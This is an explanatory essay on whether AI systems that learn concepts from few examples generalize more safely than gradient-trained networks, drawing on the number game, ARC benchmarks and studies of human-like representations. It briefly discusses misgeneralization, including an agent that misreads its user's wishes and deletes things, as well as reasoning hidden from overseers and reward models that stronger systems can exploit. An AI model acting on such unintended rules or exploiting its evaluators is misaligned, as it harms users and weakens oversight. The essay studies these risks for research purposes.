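# Do sample-efficient concept learners generalize more safely or more dangerously than gradient-trained networks?

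## How a learner gets from a few examples to a concept

Concept learning is the step from particular examples to a general rule that also covers new cases. A child who has heard the word "dog" for two or three animals can use it for the next dog, and a spam filter learns to recognize new spam from several thousand labelled emails. Learners differ widely in *sample efficiency*, which is how few examples they need to reach a given level of performance. People learn many concepts from one or two examples. So do some computer models that search for short programs, and so do large language models when a user puts a few examples in the prompt. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) step by step to reduce its error on training data, usually need far more.

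Examples rarely determine a single rule, and this creates a safety problem. Whoever chose the examples had an *intended concept* in mind, but other rules, called *unintended hypotheses*, fit the same examples and differ from it on new cases. A learner that adopts one of these can act with full competence while following the wrong rule, which researchers call *misgeneralization*. Whether sample-efficient learners misgeneralize more or less often than gradient-trained networks is an open question. They might do so more often because a few examples leave many rival rules possible, or less often because a learner can succeed with so few examples only if it already favors the right kind of rule. Few experiments have tested this directly, and most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

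### The number game

In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised a small game that illustrates most of the problem of learning a concept from a few examples. He asked people to imagine that he had written short computer programs that take a natural number and return "yes" or "no" according to whether it satisfies a simple concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". The player sees a few numbers that get a "yes" and has to judge which others would. *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9*, from a University of Edinburgh course, describes a version in which the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the teacher picks the examples at random from those that satisfy the concept.

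Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. Most people think of powers of two, but the examples also fit "even numbers", "all numbers from 1 to 100", "powers of two except 32", "powers of two, and also 37" and the bare list of the four numbers. This is called *underdetermination* because several hypotheses fit the same examples and none can be ruled out by logic alone.

The learner can use Bayes' rule to choose among hypotheses. It starts with a *prior*, the weight P(h) it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any examples. It then computes the *likelihood*, P(X | h), the probability of getting exactly the examples X if h were the true concept. Finally, it multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the weight each hypothesis has after the examples.

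In the number game the likelihood is easy to calculate. If the teacher draws at random from a concept with |h| members, every member has a chance of 1/|h| on each draw, so n draws together have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. A smaller concept therefore gives its own members a higher probability, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers call this the size principle. For the four examples it works out as follows (leaving 1 out of the powers of two):

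| Rule | Members from 1 to 100 | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16, 64, relative to "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 |
| Powers of two, and also 37 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Even numbers | 50 | about 1/4,800 |
| All numbers | 100 | about 1/77,000 |

After four examples that are all powers of two, the likelihood favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, before taking the prior into account. Four random draws from the fifty even numbers could all be powers of two, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

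The hypotheses in the top two rows are harder to rule out. "Powers of two except 32" has five members rather than six, so its likelihood is (6/5)⁴, or about two, times that of "powers of two". The bare list has a higher likelihood still, because likelihood is always highest for the tightest rule that fits the examples, and the tightest rule is to memorize them. Only the prior counts against these hypotheses, and a common choice is a prior that favours short descriptions. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey of models that represent concepts as programs, describes how researchers assign higher prior probabilities to shorter and simpler expressions, in line with Occam's razor. In the simplest version, each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. If writing "except 32" takes ten more bits, the prior favours "powers of two" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The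 four examples reduce that lead by a factor of about two, leaving "powers of two" ahead by almost 500 to 1.

How many examples would overturn that lead? The arithmetic is simplest in logarithms, where Bayes' rule becomes addition:

$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid X)}{P(h_2\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid h_1)}{P(x_i\mid h_2)}$$

If the draws are independent, the posterior log-odds between two hypotheses equal the prior log-odds plus the sum of the examples' log-likelihood ratios. Each draw that isn't 32 adds log₂(6/5), about 0.26 bits, in favour of the exception. Thirty-eight such draws give 9.995 bits, just under the ten required, and the thirty-ninth brings the total above ten. If the concept were "powers of two", 39 draws without a 32 would occur about once in 1,200 attempts, so by then it is reasonable to suspect the exception. But if the teacher meant "powers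 of two except 32" from the start, a learner with this prior holds the wrong rule through 38 consecutive correct examples. Each draw gives much stronger evidence against "even numbers", about 3 bits.

More data helps a learner choose between two hypotheses only if some of it falls where their predictions differ. An example that both predict equally well adds log 1, which is zero, to the log odds between them. For instance, the rules "powers of two" and "powers of two up to 100, and multiples of seven above that" have the same members between 1 and 100. If the teacher draws only from that range, even a million examples leave the odds between the two rules unchanged from the prior.

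The size principle also assumes that the teacher draws examples at random from the concept. If the teacher instead picks numbers without regard to the concept and answers yes or no to each, every rule that fits gives each "yes" a probability of one. The likelihood ratios are then all 1, and the four examples no longer favour powers of two over even numbers. Only a "no" for some even number, such as 10, would separate them. A learner that wrongly assumes random draws from the concept will be far too confident in narrow rules. This is one form of *misspecification*. The other is a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the true rule, in which case the posterior concentrates on whichever wrong rule fits best.

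To decide about a new number, a Bayesian learner doesn't have to commit to one hypothesis. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, an online tutorial, describes the prediction as a weighted vote:

$$p(y\in C\mid X)=\sum_{h}\mathbf{1}[y\in h]\;p(h\mid X)$$

The probability that y belongs to the concept C is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that contain y. Suppose the only candidates are "powers of two" and "even numbers", with equal priors, and "powers of two except 32" at its ten-bit disadvantage. After the single example 16, the chance that 10 belongs is about 11%. After all four examples it has dropped to 0.02%, while the chance that 32 belongs stands at 99.8%. Tenenbaum observed a similar shift in people, whose judgments moved from a loose, similarity-like pattern to a sharp, rule-like one as the examples accumulated. The model reproduces both patterns with one mechanism. Early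 on, many hypotheses share the weight and their votes blur together; later one of them holds nearly all of it. (People also go wrong in this kind of task, in ways that psychologists have catalogued.)

### Three ways to learn a concept

*Bayesian program induction* applies the same reasoning to richer concepts. It searches for short programs that explain the examples and weights them by Bayes' rule. The best-known case is Bayesian program learning, a model of handwriting that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015. They tested it on Omniglot, which Parab describes as 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, recorded both as images and as pen strokes.

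In this model, a character is a small drawing program. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each from simple pen movements, and specifies how the strokes relate. A new stroke may start on its own or attach to the beginning, middle or end of an earlier one. Each run of the program produces one handwritten instance, with slight variations in the pen movements and stroke placement. To learn a character from one image, the model searches for sequences of strokes that could have produced it, scores each by prior times likelihood, and keeps a few of the best. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it measures how well the programs inferred from one image account for the other.

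In the main test, people and machines were given a single image of an unfamiliar character and had to pick its match from twenty characters in the same alphabet. People made errors 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%. A deep convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition, made errors 13.5% of the time, and a network trained specifically to compare pairs of images 8.0%. The model could learn a character from one example because it had already learned a library of pen movements, and expectations about how strokes join, from 30 other alphabets in the collection.

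In 2019 the same three researchers reviewed the work that followed. Other groups had made notable progress on one-shot classification, though often on easier versions of the test. They had made much less progress on the other tasks, which include drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet. A network can get good at telling characters apart without learning anything like a procedure for drawing them.

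*Gradient training* has no list of hypotheses and no explicit prior. The network starts with random weights w, processes some examples and computes a loss L(w), a number that measures how wrong its outputs were. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here η sets the step size, and the procedure repeats the step thousands or billions of times. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe this as a series of small adjustments to the connection weights. They contrast this kind of pattern recognition with building causal models, which they see as the hallmark of human learning. They also expected future networks to acquire useful biases from earlier tasks and to learn new tasks from very little data, a forecast that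 has held up well.

In the number game, the loss only partly determines how a network generalizes. A network trained to answer yes or no, and given only the four positive examples, can reach almost zero loss by saying yes to everything. If it is instead trained to predict the next draw, with the negative log-probability of each draw as its loss, the size principle applies again. Spreading the probability over fifty even numbers gives a loss of log₂ 50, about 5.6 bits per example, while spreading it over six powers of two gives only 2.6. (Language models train on this second type of loss, but predict words or pieces of words.) Memorizing the four examples gives the lowest loss, 2 bits, and the loss doesn't penalize arbitrary exceptions. If a trained network nonetheless generalizes sensibly, the reason is its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another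 that fits equally well. A prior is an inductive bias that someone has written down, but a network's bias is implicit in the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training procedure, so researchers have to discover it by experiment.

*In-context learning* is what a language model does when a user writes "2, 8, 16, 64" in a prompt and asks for other numbers of the same kind. The weights stay fixed. Any inference happens in the values the network computes as it processes the prompt, and it is lost when the prompt is gone unless the system saves notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an extended version, built on an openly available language model, for games whose rules the player has to discover. Each agent tests hypotheses about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, ruled-out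 hypotheses, and reusable scripts to files that it consults later. No weights change in response to the test games.

In-context learning complicates the contrast between efficient learners and gradient-trained networks, because a language model is a gradient-trained network that can also learn quickly from a prompt. What it learned slowly from a vast amount of text serves as something like a prior for this quick learning. In-context learning can also involve program induction. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models write each game's mechanism as an executable program, check it against the history of play and plan by simulating the game with it. Program induction, gradient training and in-context learning are best understood as ways of learning, and one system can use all three.

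### How far apart people and models are

The most widely used test of learning from few examples is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a fresh grid, getting every cell right. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers is little use. Underdetermination is built into the format. Suppose that in three pairs the largest shape turns red, and that in all three the largest shape also happens to stand furthest left. "Redden the largest" and "redden the leftmost" then fit equally well, and the solver finds out which one the puzzle's author meant only if the test grid separates them. (How often programs that fit the pairs turn out to be the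 wrong ones is a matter with its own experiments.)

All three ways of learning have been tested on these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program inducer that contains no neural network. It searches for programs that compress the example pairs and returns an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small transformer, the network design behind language models, from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network scored 44% on the first edition and 7% on the second. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on this year's competition, mentions a larger network, also trained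 from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the second edition's public leaderboard. Frieder's agents, which start from a pretrained language model, reached 87.22 on that leaderboard. The winning entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Those figures come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Vakde's result shows that gradient training can extract a lot from a thousand puzzles, so gradient-trained networks don't need large amounts of data in every domain. Frieder's result suggests that a system gains a lot from knowledge acquired elsewhere, as Bayesian program learning did from its thirty alphabets.

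The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and replaced the grid pairs with small games. The player gets a 64×64 grid and a set of legal actions but no instructions, and must work out the goal. The benchmark measures learning by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a new environment on first contact (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that baseline keeps only 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

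In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues put the best verified result in July at 7.78%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, according to Faisal.

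Those top scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The near-perfect results come from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that an earlier model's scores rose when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were compacted. Much of the shortfall under the standard harness therefore seems to come from forgetting, so it is weak evidence of how much a model infers from each move. The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with human players, who also keep their train of thought between moves.

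On this test, the best models now match or beat people at learning from little experience. But the games suit fast inference because, as ARC Prize stresses, their mechanics are deterministic and their goals are closed-ended. When two hypotheses predict different outcomes for an action, trying it eliminates one of them, whereas each example in the number game shifted the log-odds by only 0.26 bits. A player can also choose which action to try, while someone given three fixed grid pairs cannot ask for a fourth with the largest shape on the right.

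Action counts also leave out what a model learned before the game began, and the gap between people and models in that earlier data is still vast. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) put the language a child receives during early development at between 10⁷ and 10⁸ words, and the training data of modern language models often at 10¹² to 10¹³, which is ten thousand to a million times as much. To see what a network can learn from the language children hear, they trained small language models on transcripts of home recordings from twenty English-speaking families. Trained on all the transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a version of GPT-2 picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On a test of basic world knowledge it stayed at 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which had less language than a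 child hears and nothing to look at or touch. But adding text brought diminishing returns. On larger sets of synthetic dialogue, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of words, so each equal gain required multiplying the data again.

Adding pictures doesn't close the gap by itself. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The models performed near chance on tests of word and sentence understanding. When trained on a comparable quantity of captioned photographs, the same designs came close to a standard model trained on web-scale data. The difference lies in how well the words match the images, which Lin and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 1 at about 0.92 for the captions and 0.01 for the children's recordings. People at home mostly don't describe what the child is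 looking at, yet children still learn from this material. The sample efficiency of these networks therefore depends heavily on how well the words and images in their training data match, so a single figure can't describe the gap.

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, give the best reason to think that the gap is narrower for some parts of language. They recorded eight children at home over much of their first thousand days, which yielded 6 to 27 million words per child, and trained a randomly initialized network on each child's input in the order it occurred. The network discovered units close to English speech sounds and acquired thousands of words, at a pace that tracked the child's. The comparison is limited because the network heard clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, without household noise, and because "acquiring" a word meant finding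 a sequence of sounds that had become reliably predictable. This does not require knowing what the word refers to, which is where Lin and colleagues' models failed.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A frontier model needs thousands of times more language than a child to become competent, but once competent it can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than an adult. The origin of the prior therefore matters for safety. A person's prior comes from evolution and a childhood among other people, while the language model's comes from gradient training on text. Even if the two learn a new task at similar speeds, they may generalize differently to cases the examples don't cover.

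### Three measures of safety

A learner can be "safer" in several senses, three of which can vary independently. The first is how often it adopts an unintended hypothesis. Measuring this requires test cases on which the intended concept and its rivals give different answers, because a learner using any of them could score well on cases where they agree. The second is how much harm an unintended hypothesis causes, which depends on the rule and the setting. Calling 32 "not a power of two" does no harm, but an agent that has mistaken what its user wants deleted can do lasting damage, and it deletes more the more competently it acts. The third is whether the learner or a person notices the problem before it causes harm. The learner might recognize that its examples are ambiguous and ask, or a person might inspect the rule or catch a failure in testing.

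A learner that adopts the wrong rule less often can still leave more errors uncaught. Suppose one system adopts the wrong rule in 2% of tasks, and its overseers catch 10% of those cases in time. Another adopts the wrong rule in 10% of tasks, but its overseers catch 90% of them. Uncaught errors then occur in 1.8% of the first system's tasks and 1% of the second's. If the first system's errors are also more harmful, the difference in total harm is larger still. Most experiments on generalization report only how often the learner goes wrong, so they can't show which learner is safer overall.

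The form of the learned rule also makes a practical difference to detection. Case and Danger can read every step of their program inducer's reasoning because the reasoning consists of programs. A rule stored across millions of weights can't be read this way. In-context learning falls in between, and how much of it people can read depends on engineering choices. GPT-6 Astra's visible notes record a game's mechanics in a compact notation that ARC Prize's staff could follow, but the adapter that raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9% carries forward a reasoning state that they cannot see.

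## The case that sample-efficient learners are safer

People are the main reason for optimism about sample-efficient learners, because they need few examples and often end up with roughly the concept their teacher had in mind. Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in the November 2025 podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel said that models need much more data than people do, and that it is harder to teach a model what one wants than to teach a person, whatever the amount of data. He thought the two problems might be related.

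Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He later asked whether it is hard to align AI systems with human values because their ability to learn those values, and their ability to act on them, are fragile. He also asked whether both weaknesses are cases of unreliable generalization, which a system that generalized as well as a person might largely avoid. He called these questions "right now still unanswerable".

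One of Sutskever's examples is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, because she already has a sense of how well she is doing. He accepts that evolution might explain this, since people may inherit a strong prior for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their distant ancestors did neither. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning in general, rather than a complicated prior.

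That conclusion is somewhat at odds with the hope about values. Later in the interview, Sutskever says that evolution built social desires, such as the wish to be well regarded, into the brain, and that he has no good hypothesis for how. If human values depend on that inheritance, a machine could learn mathematics as reliably as a person and still not care about what people care about. People learn fast and have fairly robust values, but one may not cause the other.

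Ten months after the interview, GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games in about half as many moves as a typical successful human. If Sutskever's suggestion is right, models that have become so much better at learning unfamiliar games should also have become more reliable at learning what people want, which researchers could test.

### Sharing the teacher's concepts

The arithmetic of the number game gives a more precise reason to expect sample-efficient learners to be safer. The less weight a learner's prior gives the intended concept, the more evidence it needs from the examples. So a learner that regularly reaches the intended concept after three or four examples, across many different concepts, must have given those concepts considerable weight from the start. It already groups things much as its teacher does, so its guesses about new cases should tend to match the teacher's.

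*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) illustrates the point with a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both see the same flask, but the alchemist would probably learn little because he lacks the concepts that make the demonstration informative.

They turn this into a theory by comparing how a teacher and a student judge similarity. Each answers questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" Suppose the student's answer differs from the teacher's with probability ε. The teacher now describes a new object by answering such questions about it, and the student interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity. This works like a noisy telephone line that flips a fraction ε of the bits, and each answer carries only

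$$C = 1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. The number of answers the student needs grows as 1/C. With perfect agreement, C is 1. If the two disagree on one question in ten, the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and if they disagree on one in four, more than five times as many. At one in two, the answers carry no information at all.

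Once more than half the answers are reversed, the student does better as the share rises. A student who knows that nine answers in ten are reversed can reverse them all, leaving an error rate of one in ten. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, in which very human-like and very unhuman-like learners both need few examples and those in the middle need the most.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image-recognition networks. They measured how human-like each network was by correlating its similarity scores with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Then they froze each network and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognize new categories from 1 to 80 examples each. The most human-like networks did best at every number of examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on unusual images of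 familiar categories. The table gives the percentage of images that each group identified correctly on the first guess.

| Test images | Five most human-like networks | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

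These differences are large, but each group contains only five networks, which differ in many ways besides human-likeness. Across all 491 networks, human-likeness still predicted performance after correcting for accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it accounted for only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The theory also may not explain the upturn in performance among the least human-like networks. It applies to students who disagree with the teacher more than half the time, and these networks may just have had other strengths. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

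### From pictures to values

Recognizing sketches is very different from learning what people value, which Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) study in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They describe a household robot that steals some candy and receives a mild penalty. Its owner wants it to stop stealing candy and to avoid everything else she would consider harmful, without it first having to try each one. Whether one penalty achieves this depends on which actions the robot treats as similar to stealing candy.

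Their experiment used fifty short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality, and later for nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The learner was a simple statistical model with a fixed table of how similar each action was to every other. The researchers took this table from one of about twenty language models. On each of 1,000 turns, the learner chose one of ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of the human rating. A choice counted as bad if the action was rated below 50. The learner practised on 25 of the actions, and then the researchers switched learning off and had it choose among the other 25.

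Learners with more human-like similarity tables did better on the unfamiliar actions. For morality, the rank correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.63, and for the number of bad actions it was −0.69. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) Most of the other qualities gave similar results. The exception was difficulty, where a human-like table gave no advantage on unfamiliar actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

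The evidence on safety *during* learning is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers measured human-likeness over all fifty actions, more human-like learners took slightly more bad actions during practice for four of the ten qualities: morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. The correlations were small (0.10 to 0.22), and for morality, compassion and loyalty the sign reversed when they measured human-likeness on the practice actions alone. It is hard to claim that exploration is safe when the result for morality depends on the choice of measure.

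In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues replaced the similarity table with one based on the length of each description, which is unrelated to ethics. When learning morality ratings, the length-based learner took 594 bad actions in 1,000 turns, compared with 38 for a learner using human similarity judgments. The length-based table did better when the task was to prefer long descriptions. A strong prior of the wrong kind can be worse than no prior. In simulations with artificially corrupted tables, a sufficiently bad table did worse than a standard method that used no similarity information.

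This test was already too easy for language models by 2024. When Wynn and colleagues had nine of them choose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged about three. The models made so few mistakes that differences in human-likeness could hardly matter, and the correlation between human-likeness and average rating fell to 0.1.

Both studies compare learners that already differ in human-likeness or start from different tables. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) instead made existing image networks more human-like in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. This is stronger evidence because each network can be compared with itself before the change. *Nature* has since published the work (Google DeepMind, 2025).

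The researchers began with human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They adjusted one large network until it gave similar answers, then used it to generate judgments about a much larger set of images. They fine-tuned other networks on these judgments, which means they gave already trained networks further gradient training. They mainly wanted to correct how networks grouped things into broad categories. One standard network placed lizards close to plants and fruit because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the adjustment, it placed them near other animals.

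They then tested whether the networks could learn a category from a single labelled image. Performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection, in one case by a factor of 2.7. Accuracy on the photographs that fool most networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, and all the networks got better at recognizing categories when test images came from different subgroups than the training images. Their uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people hesitated rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

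This is the best evidence that more human-like concepts make a network more sample-efficient and more robust. It came from ordinary gradient training, so a network can acquire human-like concepts without a different kind of learning algorithm.

### Does efficiency imply human-like concepts?

All three studies start with human-like representations and measure how well the learner does. The safety argument depends on the reverse inference, from efficient learning to human-like concepts, which doesn't follow automatically. As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 100 learners have human-like concepts, and that 80% of those 10 learn from few examples, as do 40% of the other 90. Then 8 learners are efficient and human-like, while 36 are efficient but not human-like, so an efficient learner picked at random has only an 18% chance of sharing human concepts.

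The U-shaped relation suggests this is a real possibility. The least human-like networks learned new categories from fewer examples than the moderately human-like ones, so anyone using learning speed to pick the more human-like of the two groups would have picked the wrong one.

A defender of the argument can reply that the kind of efficiency matters, because a learner that quickly finds the concepts people intended must favour those concepts, however strange it is in other ways. This is correct, but only for the concepts and test cases that someone has tried. Tests can't distinguish between two rules that agree on every test case, such as rules in the number game that differ only above 100. Success in one domain also doesn't guarantee success in another. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured human-likeness on photographs of ordinary objects, and it predicted few-shot learning less well for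 pictures of clothing and even less well for handwritten digits. A learner that needs only a few examples to learn a bird species or the rules of a game may need many more to learn what counts as a betrayal of trust.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining a network on a larger image collection tended to make it both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. Some of the efficiency in their results therefore came from more pretraining data.

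### Examples that people can check

Another argument for safety is that developers can give a sample-efficient learner better examples, because they can spend more time on each one. Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of expert time for preparing examples. If the learner needs a million examples, that leaves 36 seconds for each. If it needs only a thousand, that leaves ten hours for each, enough for several experts to argue about a hard case and write down their reasons.

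*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats the supervision of advanced AI as a problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* points out that developers can combine many cheap examples with a few very good ones. It describes each mix as a quality-quantity curve and considers how likely alignment is for a given curve, so that developers can decide which to follow. It also gives one reason to expect that developers will need less data: larger models are more sample-efficient than smaller ones, especially after training on a large body of general text.

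An early demonstration came from *LIMA* ("less is more for alignment", 2023). At the time, developers often turned a raw language model into an assistant with millions of examples or human ratings. *LIMA* fine-tuned a strong model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and the model gave remarkably good answers. Its safety was less impressive. Only 13 of the examples dealt with safety, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A person could have read all 13 examples in a few minutes and found nothing wrong with them.

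Checking examples one at a time catches wrong labels, but it doesn't rule out unintended rules that also fit the examples. All four examples in the number game were correct, and "powers of two except 32" still fitted them. A small set helps a little, because a reviewer can compare the examples and look for accidental patterns. But the reviewer has to think of the rival rule first, which may be hard for someone who already has the intended concept in mind.

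Each mistake also matters more in a small set. If one of the four numbers were a mistaken 10, a learner that didn't allow for errors would rule out "powers of two". A language model given the thousand checked examples has also been trained on a vast body of text that nobody has checked in the same way, and that text largely determines how the model extends the examples to new cases. The argument is therefore strongest for a learner whose prior people can also examine, such as a program inducer with a small, explicit library of building blocks.

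### Borrowing human generalization

If a learner states its hypothesis explicitly, people can inspect the rule as well as the examples. Someone who reads "powers of two except 32" can object before 32 comes up. This works only if the rule is short and clear enough to follow, which real induced programs sometimes aren't. Inspection would help most with the detection measure of safety, since the learner might choose the wrong rule just as often but people would catch it earlier.

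Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed using this kind of inspection to replace a network's prior with a human one. He called the idea "learning the prior", and others call it imitative generalization. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, his diagnosis is that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs", which more data of the same kind would not fix.

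Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explains it with a dog-breed example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A developer has a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The developer wants labels for a second set, D′, in which some huskies are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the first set. So does "an image with many white pixels in the bottom half is a husky". A network may have no preference for the first rule, but a person certainly does. The procedure uses that preference in four steps:

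1. People judge how plausible various written instructions for labelling dogs are, before seeing whether the instructions fit the data. A model learns to predict these judgments, which gives a human prior over instructions z.
2. People judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x if the instructions z are correct. A model learns to predict these judgments too, which gives a human likelihood.
3. A search looks for the instructions that score best on the two combined, while the developer keeps updating both models with human judgments on the instructions the search turns up.
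4. People follow the winning instructions to label a sample of photographs from D′, and a final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The third step maximizes

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_{\text{human}}(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

This is Bayes' rule in the same logarithmic form as in the number game, with people supplying both terms. The white-pixel rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the sensible rule does, so the second term can't distinguish between them, but people give the white-pixel rule a very low score on the first term. People following explicit instructions apply the rules to the new photographs, so the networks never have to extend a rule from snow to grass. They only imitate people on the same kinds of material they trained on.

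Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", with good reason. Searching through long texts is difficult because small changes in wording don't provide a gradient to follow. Some knowledge may not fit into words. People recognize faces and dogs without being able to say how, and it is hard to imagine written instructions that would let a person predict how a protein folds. One alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes explaining what each part does. But a false note could fit the data too, such as one that labels a snow detector as a husky detector. People would have to catch the error by noticing that this part ignores ears, tail and fur.

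Imitative generalization would also make a system generalize more like a person without making it learn from fewer examples, two things that the case for sample efficiency tends to combine. If the scheme worked, the safety would come from the human prior. Its networks could need as much data as any others, including many human judgments to learn the prior and the likelihood.

### Are values the easy part?

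The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that an AI system's values will probably carry over to new situations better than its skills. He was responding to a common worry that as AI systems improve, their skills will carry over and their good behaviour won't. Efficient learners might likewise generalize well in most domains but not in values. Millidge started from a conjecture in a technical paper about language models trained on human feedback. Such training often uses a *reward model*, a network that scores answers by how much people would approve of them. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model producing the answers.

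Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Reward models can be small additions to a large network, and developers can get them to work without much effort. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. People also discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns from ordinary text picks up a good understanding of them with little extra training. If so, values would suit sample-efficient learning, because a few examples could be enough to pick out which of the things a model already understands it should aim for.

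He adds that a system unsure whether something is good can safely assume it is bad, while skilful action requires handling uncertainty in exactly the right way. But this strategy depends on the system noticing that it is unsure, and a learner that has confidently adopted an unintended hypothesis won't notice. His claim that people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones is also doubtful, because people have approved of many things that later generations considered terrible.

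Millidge acknowledges that a reward model that rates ordinary answers accurately may still give high scores to bad ones when another system searches hard for its mistakes, especially if that system is much more powerful. He also doesn't claim to know how to make a system act on the values it understands. Critics who think better generalization improves skills more than values focus on this problem.

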